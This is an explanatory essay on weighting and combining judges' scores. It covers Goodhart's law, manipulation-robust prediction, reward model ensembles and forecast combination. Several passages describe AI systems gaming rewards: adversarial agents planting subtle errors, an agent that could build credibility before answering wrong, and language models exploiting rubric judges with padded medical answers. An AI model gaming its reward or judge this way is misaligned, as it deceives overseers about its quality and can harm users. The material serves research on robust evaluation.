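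When agents work separately, the system can compute each agent's contribution as its *Shapley value*, the average difference it makes across all the teams it could join. This takes too many evaluations when agents talk to one another, so another language model reads their discussion and estimates each agent's contribution. A coordinating model then uses the agents' answers and scores to write the final answer.

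The main experiments used teams of two honest agents and three adversaries instructed to introduce subtle errors. All five ran on the same small model, and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, graded the final answers. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on open-ended research questions. Agents exchanged messages either over random links or along a chain ordered by credibility. The gains are in percentage points, relative to a coordinator without access to the scores.

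| Model and arrangement | GSM8K accuracy | Gain | Research questions accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random links | 47.5% | +8 | 52% | +51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 43% | +20 | 84% | +20 |
| Mistral 7B, random links | 12% | +6 | 86% | +14 |
| Mistral 7B, chain | 13% | +11 | 77% | −7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random links | 75.5% | +10.5 | 59% | +17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 60% | +10 | 90% | +5 |

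The scores helped in all but one of these comparisons, so Ebrahimi and colleagues overstate the consistency when they describe gains of 6 to 30 points for every model and benchmark. The gains also don't always make a system useful, since the Mistral teams still got nearly nine in ten of the mathematics problems wrong.

Majority voting, a fixed rule, was the second most effective method in the comparisons, even though most of the agents were adversaries. This may be because agents who introduce different errors rarely agree on the same wrong answer. If three adversaries did agree on one, they would win the vote.

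The system can cope with an adversarial majority because its feedback comes from outside the team, so it depends on a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers' listed baselines do not include the judge, GPT-4o mini, answering the questions by itself. If it could solve most of the problems alone, a developer might do better to use it directly. The scores would be more valuable where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with a program that has a good set of tests.

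The adversaries also had instructions to cause errors, but none to earn credibility first. An agent that helped the team with a hundred easy questions would raise its score just as an honest one would, and the coordinator would then give its answer more weight on the question it deliberately answered wrong.

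## How a weighted score is gamed once it becomes a target

Even when every source is honest, a weighted score can go wrong because the people or models it grades learn what it rewards. If entrants in a competition know that judge A holds two thirds of the weight, they will write to please judge A. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them to steer the economy.

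### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. These often occur together, but the choice of weights affects each one differently.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the answers with the highest scores tend to be those whose errors happened to raise their scores. Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 2 and everything is normally distributed. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, three points better than average under the learned weights, whose error variance is 0.67, but only 2.67 points better under equal weights. Learned weights therefore reduce this form of the problem, though no imperfect measure avoids it entirely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest form to beat, because a designer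 can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

The discount works well only if extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so selecting more strictly for high scores makes the outcome worse. If a source has such errors, and the chance of one larger than t falls in proportion to 1/t³, doubling the source's weight makes extreme errors in the combined score eight times as common. A bounded scale prevents this because it limits how extreme any report can be.

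*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes cases outside the range in which the designer fitted the score. Suppose an answer of x hundred words gains x points of quality from its content but loses x²/20 because length tires the reader. On answers of up to 200 words, a regression gives length a weight of 0.9 points per hundred words and fits almost perfectly. A 2,000-word answer would score about 18, although its true quality is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case model insufficiency, because the penalty was too small to notice in the original data. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

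*Causal* Goodhart comes from changing a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of informative answers that also tend to be long. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high reward then yields longer answers that are no better. A regression is prone to this mistake because its weights measure correlation in past data. Equal weighting does not remove the weakness if the score still includes length.

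In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The entrants who write for judge A are another example. Gao and colleagues, who ran their experiments in 2022, considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

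### What the weights are worth to an entrant

A simple model shows how much the weights matter to someone who games the score. Suppose an entrant can raise source i's report by a points without improving anything, at a cost of (c/2)a². If each point of the final score is worth one unit to the entrant, the net benefit is

wᵢa − (c/2)a²,

which is largest when a = wᵢ/c. The entrant does this for every source, so the final score rises by

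(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) / c.

An entrant's gain from gaming the score is 1/(c × the effective number of sources). This is 0.5/c under the learned weights and 0.33/c under equal weights, so the entrant gains 50% more from gaming the learned score. Under the learned weights, two thirds of the entrant's effort goes into pleasing judge A.

However, if gaming is equally hard for every entrant, all scores rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Each entrant still wastes effort worth 0.25/c under the learned weights and 0.17/c under equal weights. With a fixed pass mark, more entrants would also pass until the designer raised the mark.

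The ranking suffers when some entrants are better at gaming than others. Let c be 1, and suppose each entrant inflates every report by a personal factor that averages 1, has a variance of v and is unrelated to the quality of the entry. If the designer subtracts the average inflation, the remaining error variance is

learned weights: 0.67 + 0.25v

equal weights: 1.00 + 0.11v.

The learned weights are more accurate until v reaches 2.4, a standard deviation of about 1.5. That is a large spread for a factor that averages 1, so moderate differences in gaming ability would not cancel the learned weights' advantage. If gaming cost half as much, a standard deviation of about 0.8 would cancel it.

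Equal weights can also make gaming worse. Suppose judge B takes a tenth as much effort to fool as A or C. Gaming then raises the final score by 0.75 under the learned weights and by 1.33 under equal weights, because equal weights double B's share. Equal weights are worse whenever fooling B takes less than a third as much effort as fooling each of the others. The weights that leave the least room for gaming are proportional to the effort needed to fool each source, whereas the most accurate weights are inversely proportional to each source's error variance. An accurate source that is easy to fool therefore needs a high weight for accuracy but a low weight to limit gaming.

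AI judges reward many features that are very easy to fake. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 12 such biases, with tests that add an irrelevant feature to an answer without changing whether it is correct. Several of the biases concern style, such as length, attractive formatting, a confident tone or citations. One example is a wrong answer that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, with a citation to an impressive-sounding book, "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". The researchers tested 18 judges and found significant biases, but susceptibility varied substantially between judges. A designer could therefore measure how easily each judge is fooled and account for that when setting the weights.

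### Committing to respond less

A designer who sees entrants gaming the score will usually refit it to the new data. Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the designer should respond less to the data than the new fit suggests.

In their model, a person has a natural value η, such as a website's true relevance to a search, and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees only

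x = η + mβγ,

where m describes how easy the data are to manipulate and β is how strongly the designer's decision responds to x. A stronger response encourages more gaming. Because people differ in gaming ability, this makes x less informative about η.

Frankel and Kartik illustrate the argument with a designer whose first regression, on data that nobody has gamed, gives a slope β of 1. Once people respond to that β, a new regression gives a smaller one. If she keeps refitting, she may reach a fixed point such as 0.7, where the regression on gamed data returns the same β that produced the gaming. They prove that the best linear rule uses a β below this fixed point.

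A worked case fits these numbers. Suppose η has a variance of 1, gaming ability is unrelated to it, and k stands for m² times the variance of γ. The expected squared error is then

(1 − β)² + kβ⁴.

The fixed point is 0.7 when k is about 0.87. The table divides the error into the part caused by less informative data and the part caused by not making the best use of the data.

| Response β | Slope a new regression would give | Error from lost information | Error from poor use of the data | Total error |
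|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first fit) | 0.53 | 0.467 | 0.408 | 0.875 |
| 0.70 (fixed point) | 0.70 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.61 (best) | 0.76 | 0.244 | 0.029 | 0.273 |
| 0 (ignore the data) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first fit is barely better than ignoring the data. Repeated refitting removes most of that error, and committing to a weaker response to the data cuts the remaining error by 9 percent. The weaker response helps because, near the fixed point, responding slightly less reduces gaming in proportion to the change, while the error from using the data imperfectly grows only with the square of that change.

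The commitment is hard to keep because a designer who has set β to 0.61 will see a regression slope of 0.76 in the new data and may be tempted to raise β, which would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik add that competition can make restraint impossible. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to other banks, so the fixed point may best describe how a competitive market behaves.

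Shrinking weights to discourage gaming differs from shrinking them to avoid overfitting, because the reason to do it would remain even with unlimited data. It also differs from making the weights equal. If a panel's weights sum to one, the designer has to multiply them all by the same factor, such as 0.87, and give the remaining weight to a constant. This discourages gaming when rewards are proportional to the score, but it does nothing in a contest where the highest score wins a fixed prize, because multiplying every score by the same factor and adding the same constant doesn't change the winner.

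Gaming can make a score more informative if the people with the highest true values also find it easiest to raise their scores, because manipulation can then make the differences between people clearer. The economist Michael Spence's signalling theory describes such cases, and Frankel and Kartik note that a designer then has no reason to give the score less weight.

### A field experiment in Kenya

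In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) compared a rule that anticipates gaming with ordinary fitted rules. Their motivating example was digital lenders that use borrowers' phone use to decide how much to lend them. Borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits and adopt them.

Their method uses quadratic costs, like the model above, but lets them differ between behaviours and between people. An ordinary regression chooses weights that fit behaviour as it was before anyone had a reason to change it. The robust version predicts how people would respond to each possible set of weights, then chooses the set that would fit best after they responded.

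The first simulation was designed to show how badly standard methods can fail. The most informative of its three behaviours was also the easiest to manipulate, and the people who naturally scored high on it were ten times better at gaming than everyone else.

| Rule | Squared error if nobody games | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once to the gamed data | 3.3 | 626 |
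| Refitted twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Refitted 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Robust rule, correct costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Robust rule, wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Refitting on the data from all earlier rounds got close to the robust rule's accuracy, but only after many rounds of announcing new weights and watching people respond. When refitting used only the latest round, the weights swung back and forth and never settled. The robust rule was much worse than ordinary regression when nobody gamed the score, so a designer has to be fairly confident that people will game it before choosing the robust rule.

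Standard ways of simplifying a regression can also favour features that are easy to fake. One is LASSO, which shrinks weights and removes the least useful features. In another simulation, it removed the hard-to-fake feature first, because the easily faked one had predicted better in the original data.

For the field experiment, the researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. In some weeks, they paid participants to change one behaviour, such as sending more text messages in the evening. The size of the change showed how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. In other weeks, they offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. They told all these participants what the app was trying to guess, and randomly chose some to also see the formula and try out different behaviours with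 on-screen sliders.

Showing people the formula reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 23 percent on average, compared with about 8 percent for the robust rules. The experiment supports the claim that people respond to weights they can see and that a designer can plan for this response. But the stakes were small and each challenge lasted a week, while borrowers who need a loan have more reason to game a score and more time to learn how.

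The online appendix to the latest version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) gives the weights in both rules for guessing income. Making calls was about 14 times as costly to manipulate as sending texts.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost of manipulation | Weight in the ordinary rule | Weight in the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.499 | −0.101 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.141 | not used |
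| Evening texts | 0.057 | not used | −0.120 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.657 | 0.531 |

The robust rule cut the weight on sent texts by four fifths but the weight on calls by only one fifth, so calls' share of the total size of the weights rose from about half to about 70 percent. Guarding against gaming made these weights more unequal because calls, which already had the largest weight, were also the hardest to fake.

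The appendix also uses the researchers' model to predict how much accuracy each rule would lose if people saw it. For income, the ordinary rule's typical error would rise by 8.5 percent and the robust rule's by only 0.2 percent. For a test of intelligence, the error would rise by less than 1 percent under either rule, so planning for gaming would hardly matter. Even rough estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change helped. If the robust rule for income were based on a survey about hypothetical incentives, its error would rise by 1.9 percent, although the survey greatly understated how much that difficulty varied between behaviours.

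None of these rules used equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed rule would have done better than an ordinary regression. It does suggest that a designer who worries about gaming should measure how hard each feature is to fake before making the weights more equal.

### Training against a reward model

Training a language model to raise its score searches for weaknesses much more thoroughly than a week of phone challenges does. Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this search continues. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they always knew the "true" score, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

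They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it produces answers with higher rewards. They measured how far either method had moved the model's output from its original distribution by the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Writing this distance as d, they found that the change in the true score closely followed

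best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are positive numbers estimated separately for each method and reward model.

Under best-of-n, the true score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at twice that distance. The reward being optimised keeps rising throughout, so it does not reveal the decline. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline and raised the peak, but the curves kept the same shape. A single reward model behaves much like a panel that gives one source all the weight, so the natural next step was to combine several reward models.

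### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar and colleagues, compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The simplest is to take the mean. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The uncertainty-penalised rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

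For example, suppose three reward models give one answer 8, 7 and 3 and another answer 6, 5 and 5.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Worst case | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.67 | 5.22 |

The mean ranks the first answer higher, while the other two rules rank the second higher because the models give it similar scores. An answer that exploits a quirk of one or two models tends to get conflicting scores from the ensemble, so the two cautious rules reward the language model less for producing such an answer. None of the three rules learns a separate weight for each model.

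The two cautious rules practically eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it without lowering performance. These experiments again used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

The same year, Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal and colleagues concluded more cautiously in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training with ensembles whose members had also gone through separate pretraining, the much longer first stage. Separate pretraining made the ensembles more robust, but their members still shared some errors, such as overrating answers formatted as lists,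 and the language model learned to exploit them.

None of these rules can remove an error that all the reward models share. If reward model i makes an error s + eᵢ, where s is the same for every model and eᵢ is its own, any weighted average whose weights sum to one still contains all of s. The worst-case rule keeps s too, because the lowest score also contains it. The variance among the scores does not depend on s, so the uncertainty penalty does not correct for it. As the ensemble averages away the models' separate errors, s becomes a larger share of the error left for the language model to exploit.

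Learned weights could help if the models share a bias to different degrees. A regression on trusted answers might then give less weight to the models that overrate lists the most. It can do this only if the training data include long or list-heavy answers that human raters marked down, and such answers may be rare before optimisation begins.

### Checklists as rewards

Developers increasingly train language models with *rubrics*, checklists written for each question. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubric's author, either a person or another language model, usually sets the weights, so they are neither equal nor fitted to trusted answers.

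Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much such training depends on the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked its answers against the same criteria.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, all three panel members rejected a growing share, by weight, of the criteria it newly marked as met. This share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upwards. The true rate of undeserved credit is probably higher, since the measure counts a credit as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it. On HealthBench, a separate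 medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the other. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that only implied what the criterion required them to state, and answers that were merely on the right topic. Judges like these would probably share many errors in an ensemble, the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models.

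A better judge did not fully solve the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that reward answers for including information but omit important kinds of failure.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that gaming results largely from the weighted sum itself, because an answer that misses the most important point can make up the lost credit on easy criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

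Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

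They then retrained the model with different versions of the reward.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
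| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure conditions) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The new weights tripled the importance of critical criteria, set those for formatting and duplicates to zero, and penalised needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical ones from about 14 to 38 percent of the total. But appropriateness did not improve. Larger weights on the hard criteria give the model more reason to meet them, but it can still collect every easy point that remains. The model of gaming costs predicts the same. Effort on a feature depends on that feature's own weight and how hard it is to fake, so raising the weight of a hard feature does not by itself discourage an entrant from faking an easy one.

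Grouping the criteria reduces the reward for meeting only the easy ones. If a group scores only when all its criteria hold, and the model meets the other two with probabilities p₂ and p₃, meeting the first adds an average of the group's weight times p₂p₃. An easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing while the model rarely meets the hard one in its group. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording the criteria. Even the best version left appropriateness well below that of the untrained model, partly because easy groups can still compensate for hard ones.

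The result holds only for some kinds of task. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all these scores. Its agreement with physicians on a separate set of medical answers was 0.62, close to the 0.65 for an average physician, so the large fall in medicine is unlikely to be only a judging error.

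The reweighting test is close to a comparison of learned and fixed weights, but the researchers chose the new weights by hand. Weights fitted to physicians' ratings might have penalised unrequested material more heavily. They might also have stopped working once the model adapted to them, as the ordinary regression did in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues.

*MetaRubric* (2026) comes closer to learned weights. It uses a language model's errors during training to revise the criteria and change the weights of groups of criteria. It also checks whether a judge still gives credit after the supporting text is removed from the answer. Because the weights and criteria change together, the method's overall performance does not show the effect of the weights alone.

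Updating the weights during training lets a developer penalise a trick soon after the model discovers it. But it is also a form of repeated refitting, which took many rounds to settle in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues. A developer would need to check progress with a judge whose score the model is not optimising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps by grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, though the stronger judge can also be wrong.

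## Ways to limit the damage while keeping learned weights

A designer can choose weights between fully fitted and equal. Such designs usually give up some accuracy on unchanged data to reduce the harm when a source gets worse, becomes adversarial or meets unfamiliar cases. They differ in how much accuracy they give up and which of these failures they guard against.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

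*Shrinkage* moves the fitted weights part of the way towards equal ones:

w = (1 − s) × fitted weights + s × equal weights,

where s lies between 0 and 1. It needs no data beyond the cases used for fitting. With s at 1/2, the weights of judges A, B and C change from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The table shows the effect on the error variance, and how high A's variance must rise before equal weights do better.

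| s | Weights of A, B and C | No change | A's variance rises to 9 | Equal weights do better once A's variance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitted) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.67 | 4.22 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.41 | 2.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.8 |
| 3/4 | 0.42, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.85 | 2.24 | 3.3 |
| 1 (equal) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.89 | – |

Shrinking the fitted weights slightly toward equal weights loses little accuracy on unchanged data. If the fitted weights are optimal and equal weights would raise the error variance by G, moving a fraction s of the way to equal weights raises it by s²G. Moving halfway therefore gives up only a quarter of the advantage.

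Shrinkage also reduces estimation error. Let F be the expected extra error from fitting the weights to a limited sample. Because shrinkage multiplies the sampling error in each weight by 1 − s, the expected excess over the optimum becomes

s²G + (1 − s)²F,

which is smallest at s = F / (F + G). In the earlier example of two sources with variances of 1 and 1.5, 12 past cases give an F of 0.05, while G is 0.025. The best s is then 2/3, and the error variance is 0.617, compared with 0.625 for equal weights and 0.650 for fitted ones. The right amount of shrinkage beats both.

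However, the designer has to estimate that amount. Sampling noise makes fitted weights look more unequal than the best weights are, so she will tend to overestimate G and shrink too little. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* describes the choice in similar terms. Equal weights minimise estimation error but make no use of past data about the sources.

Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, gave shrinkage a Bayesian reading. The designer starts with a prior belief that the best weights are close to equal, and the data then move her away from it. With two sources, let the prior for the best weight have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of τ², and let the fitted weight have a sampling variance of v. If both distributions are normal, her updated estimate is the shrunk weight with

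s = v / (v + τ²).

If she expects the best weight to be within about 0.1 of one half, τ² is 0.01. With 24 cases, v is also 0.01, so she should set the weight halfway between the learned value and one half. Diebold and Pauly estimated the prior's strength from the data and found that heavy shrinkage was optimal in a simple example with forecasts of US gross national product.

With several sources, shrinkage can be stronger for some combinations of weights than for others. Wang and colleagues describe Diebold and Pauly's result as a matrix-weighted average of the fitted and prior weights. If two judges are nearly identical, for example, the data may be enough to estimate the pair's total weight but not how to split it between them, so the split would depend largely on the prior.

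This reading justifies shrinkage only as a remedy for small samples. With 10,000 cases in the two-source example, v is so small that s falls to about 0.002, which leaves almost no protection if a source changes or lies. A designer who worries about those failures should set a minimum value for s, whatever the sample size.

Equal weights can also be a poor target for shrinkage, because a useless source keeps at least s/n of the weight on a panel of n sources if its fitted weight isn't negative. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method by Diebold and Shin (2019) that addresses this by using LASSO to set some weights to zero, then shrinking the rest towards equality. It would suit a panel with several redundant members, but the first step could mistakenly remove a source that later proves valuable.

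### Caps and non-negative weights

Forbidding negative weights removes the most fragile combinations. In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the optimal weights were 1.33 and −0.33. If the weights cannot be negative, the better source gets all the weight. This raises the error variance from 0.80 to 1.00 on unchanged data. If the correlation disappears, the variance stays at 1.00, whereas the unrestricted weights would give 2.22. The rule does not stop one source from dominating.

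Wang and colleagues report that in two studies from 1992, regressions with non-negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as the simple average, and better than other regressions. They also note that requiring the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one is a special case of LASSO, which limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights sum to one, limiting the sum of their absolute values to one rules out negative weights. For example, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 sum to one, but their absolute values sum to 1.67.

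A cap limits each source's weight to some maximum t. If the weights are non-negative, the effective number of sources is at least 1/t. A source that lies can move the result by at most t times the size of the lie. For judges A, B and C, a cap of 1/2 gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as shrinking halfway.

The two methods agree here only because B and C are equally accurate. With variances of 1, 4 and 16, they would give different weights even if both left A with half of the total.

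| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Cap of 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Shrinkage | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.35 |

The cap loses less accuracy than shrinkage because it divides the remaining weight according to accuracy, while shrinkage gives 22 percent of the weight to the very inaccurate judge C. But the cap also doubles B's weight, so the result depends much more on B staying reliable.

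A cap has no effect on weights below it, so if fitted weights vary between 0.5 and 0.7 from sample to sample, a cap of 0.7 hardly reduces the noise. Shrinkage reduces it throughout the range. A designer with few cases therefore needs shrinkage, but one who has plenty of data and fears that a dominant source will fail may prefer a cap. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub was in the latter situation when it limited each team's weight to 0.3.

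A cap is especially useful with a weighted median. With a weight of 2/3, judge A decides the result alone. Any cap below one half makes the weighted median of these three judges the same as their plain median, so no single judge can move the result outside the range of the other two.

### Treating the simple average as another source

A designer who cannot tell whether learned or equal weights will do better can combine the two results, weighting each by its track record. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) developed such a method in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They distinguish the goal of matching the best single source from that of finding a combination that beats all of them.

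Beating all the sources requires much more data than matching the best one. Ignoring constant factors, the excess loss relative to the best of K sources over T rounds is about log(K)/T. Relative to the best weighted combination, it is about K log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K². With ten sources and 200 rounds, these are 0.012 and 0.15, a thirteenfold difference.

Their method, multi-level AFTER, uses an algorithm called AFTER that gives more weight to sources with better records and aims only to match the best one. It works in two steps:

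1. Combine the original forecasts in three ways, by simple average, by AFTER and by regression.
2. Treat the three results as new sources and combine them with AFTER.

The second step has only three candidates to weigh, so it adds little estimation error. Qian and colleagues prove that the method's average squared error exceeds that of the simple average or the regression by at most a constant divided by T, and that of the best original source by at most a constant times log(K)/T. The proof assumes that every forecast is within a fixed distance of the best possible prediction, so it would not cover a source whose forecasts can be arbitrarily wrong.

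They tested the method on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters per variable. Many forecasts were missing, so they used data sets that filled the gaps in two ways. The table gives each method's squared error relative to the simple average, with one figure for each way of filling the gaps.

| Variable | Regression | Inverse-error weights | AFTER | Multi-level AFTER |
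|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.88, 2.17 | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Real GDP growth | 1.64, 1.83 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.11, 1.13 | 1.01, 1.03 |
| Unemployment | 1.79, 1.69 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |

The multi-level method kept AFTER's gain on inflation and avoided most of its loss on GDP growth, even though one of its three candidates, the regression, performed very badly. Qian and colleagues conclude that complex methods lose to the simple average because they are "not sophisticated enough". The survey results support this only weakly, because the much simpler inverse-error weights, which ignore correlations, were never worse than the simple average and on average came within about one percentage point of the multi-level method.

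The guarantee also covers only the average error over the whole period, so the system may be slow to react to a change. For example, a second level might choose between the learned weights and equal weights for judges A, B and C. After 700 cases without a change, the learned weights' total squared error is about 233 lower. If A's variance then rises to 9, equal weights need about 100 cases to make up the difference. Scoring both sets of weights only on recent cases would shorten this delay.

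The simple average is a poor fallback if many sources are bad. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, adding an uninformative or redundant forecast made the simple average worse but hardly affected AFTER. A designer who expects some sources to lie could add the median as another candidate. The extra error from having to learn which candidate is best grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding one increases it very little.

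### Weights that follow the type of case

None of these designs solves the problem that arises when each source is good at a different type of case. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) shows how badly fixed weights can do, using an example in which one source always reports 1 and the other always reports 0. The correct answer is 1 in one domain (a type of case, such as legal drafts) and 0 in the other, so each source is perfect in its own domain.

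If the first source has weight z, the combined report is always z. The error is 1 − z in one domain and z in the other. When half of the cases come from each domain, the average error is 1/2 whatever the weight, so neither shrinkage nor a cap can reduce it.

They propose a *distribution-weighted* combination, in which source i has a weight proportional to

zᵢDᵢ(x)

on case x. Here Dᵢ(x) is the probability of drawing that case in source i's own domain, and zᵢ is a constant. In the example, each case occurs in only one domain, so the right source gets all the weight and the error is zero. Like the gates discussed earlier, this rule changes the weights from case to case. But it learns the domains from unlabelled cases and needs no trusted answers from the new mix.

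Suppose each source has an average error of at most ε in its own domain, and the new cases are a mixture of k domains. Setting the constants to each domain's share of the mixture keeps the combined error at or below ε. A designer who doesn't know the shares can make the constants equal, but the error can then be as high as about kε.

Mansour and colleagues' main result is that some set of constants keeps the error to about ε or less on every mixture. A fixed-point theorem shows that some constants give the rule almost the same error in every domain. The result for known shares then limits the error to about ε on the mixture whose shares equal those constants. Since the error is almost the same in every domain, it can't be noticeably higher on any other mixture.

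*Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) pointed out that the proof does not show how to find these constants. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) presented practical algorithms that could find them for one problem in seconds on a single processor. The right constants also depend on the true answers. If the designer knows only that each source is accurate in its own domain, the proven limit rises to 3ε.

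*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) extends the guarantees to new cases from outside all the known domains, using a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Mansour and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They trained one model per category to predict star ratings and estimated the domain probabilities from how often each word appeared in each category. The rule predicted ratings in mixed sets more accurately than a fixed weighted average. But they gave the rule each category's true share of the mixture, which a designer would rarely know.

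On unchanged data, the rule doesn't increase error variance if it classifies each domain correctly. If it misclassified a short factual answer as a legal draft and gave the three judges equal weights, the error variance for that answer would be 1.00 instead of 0.67. An adversarial entrant might exploit such mistakes by filling a short answer with legal phrases to shift weight from judge A to judges that are easier to fool.

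### Fitting to the worst mixture

If the system can't recognise the domain of each case, the designer can choose a single set of weights that does as well as possible on the worst mixture she considers likely. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, apply this idea to a model trained on data from many clients. They minimise the largest value of

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₚLₚ

over a set of possible mixtures, where Lₖ is the model's average loss on domain k and λₖ is that domain's share. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to lower this loss and shifts the shares towards the domains where the loss is highest. It needs labelled data from every domain but no forecast of the future mix.

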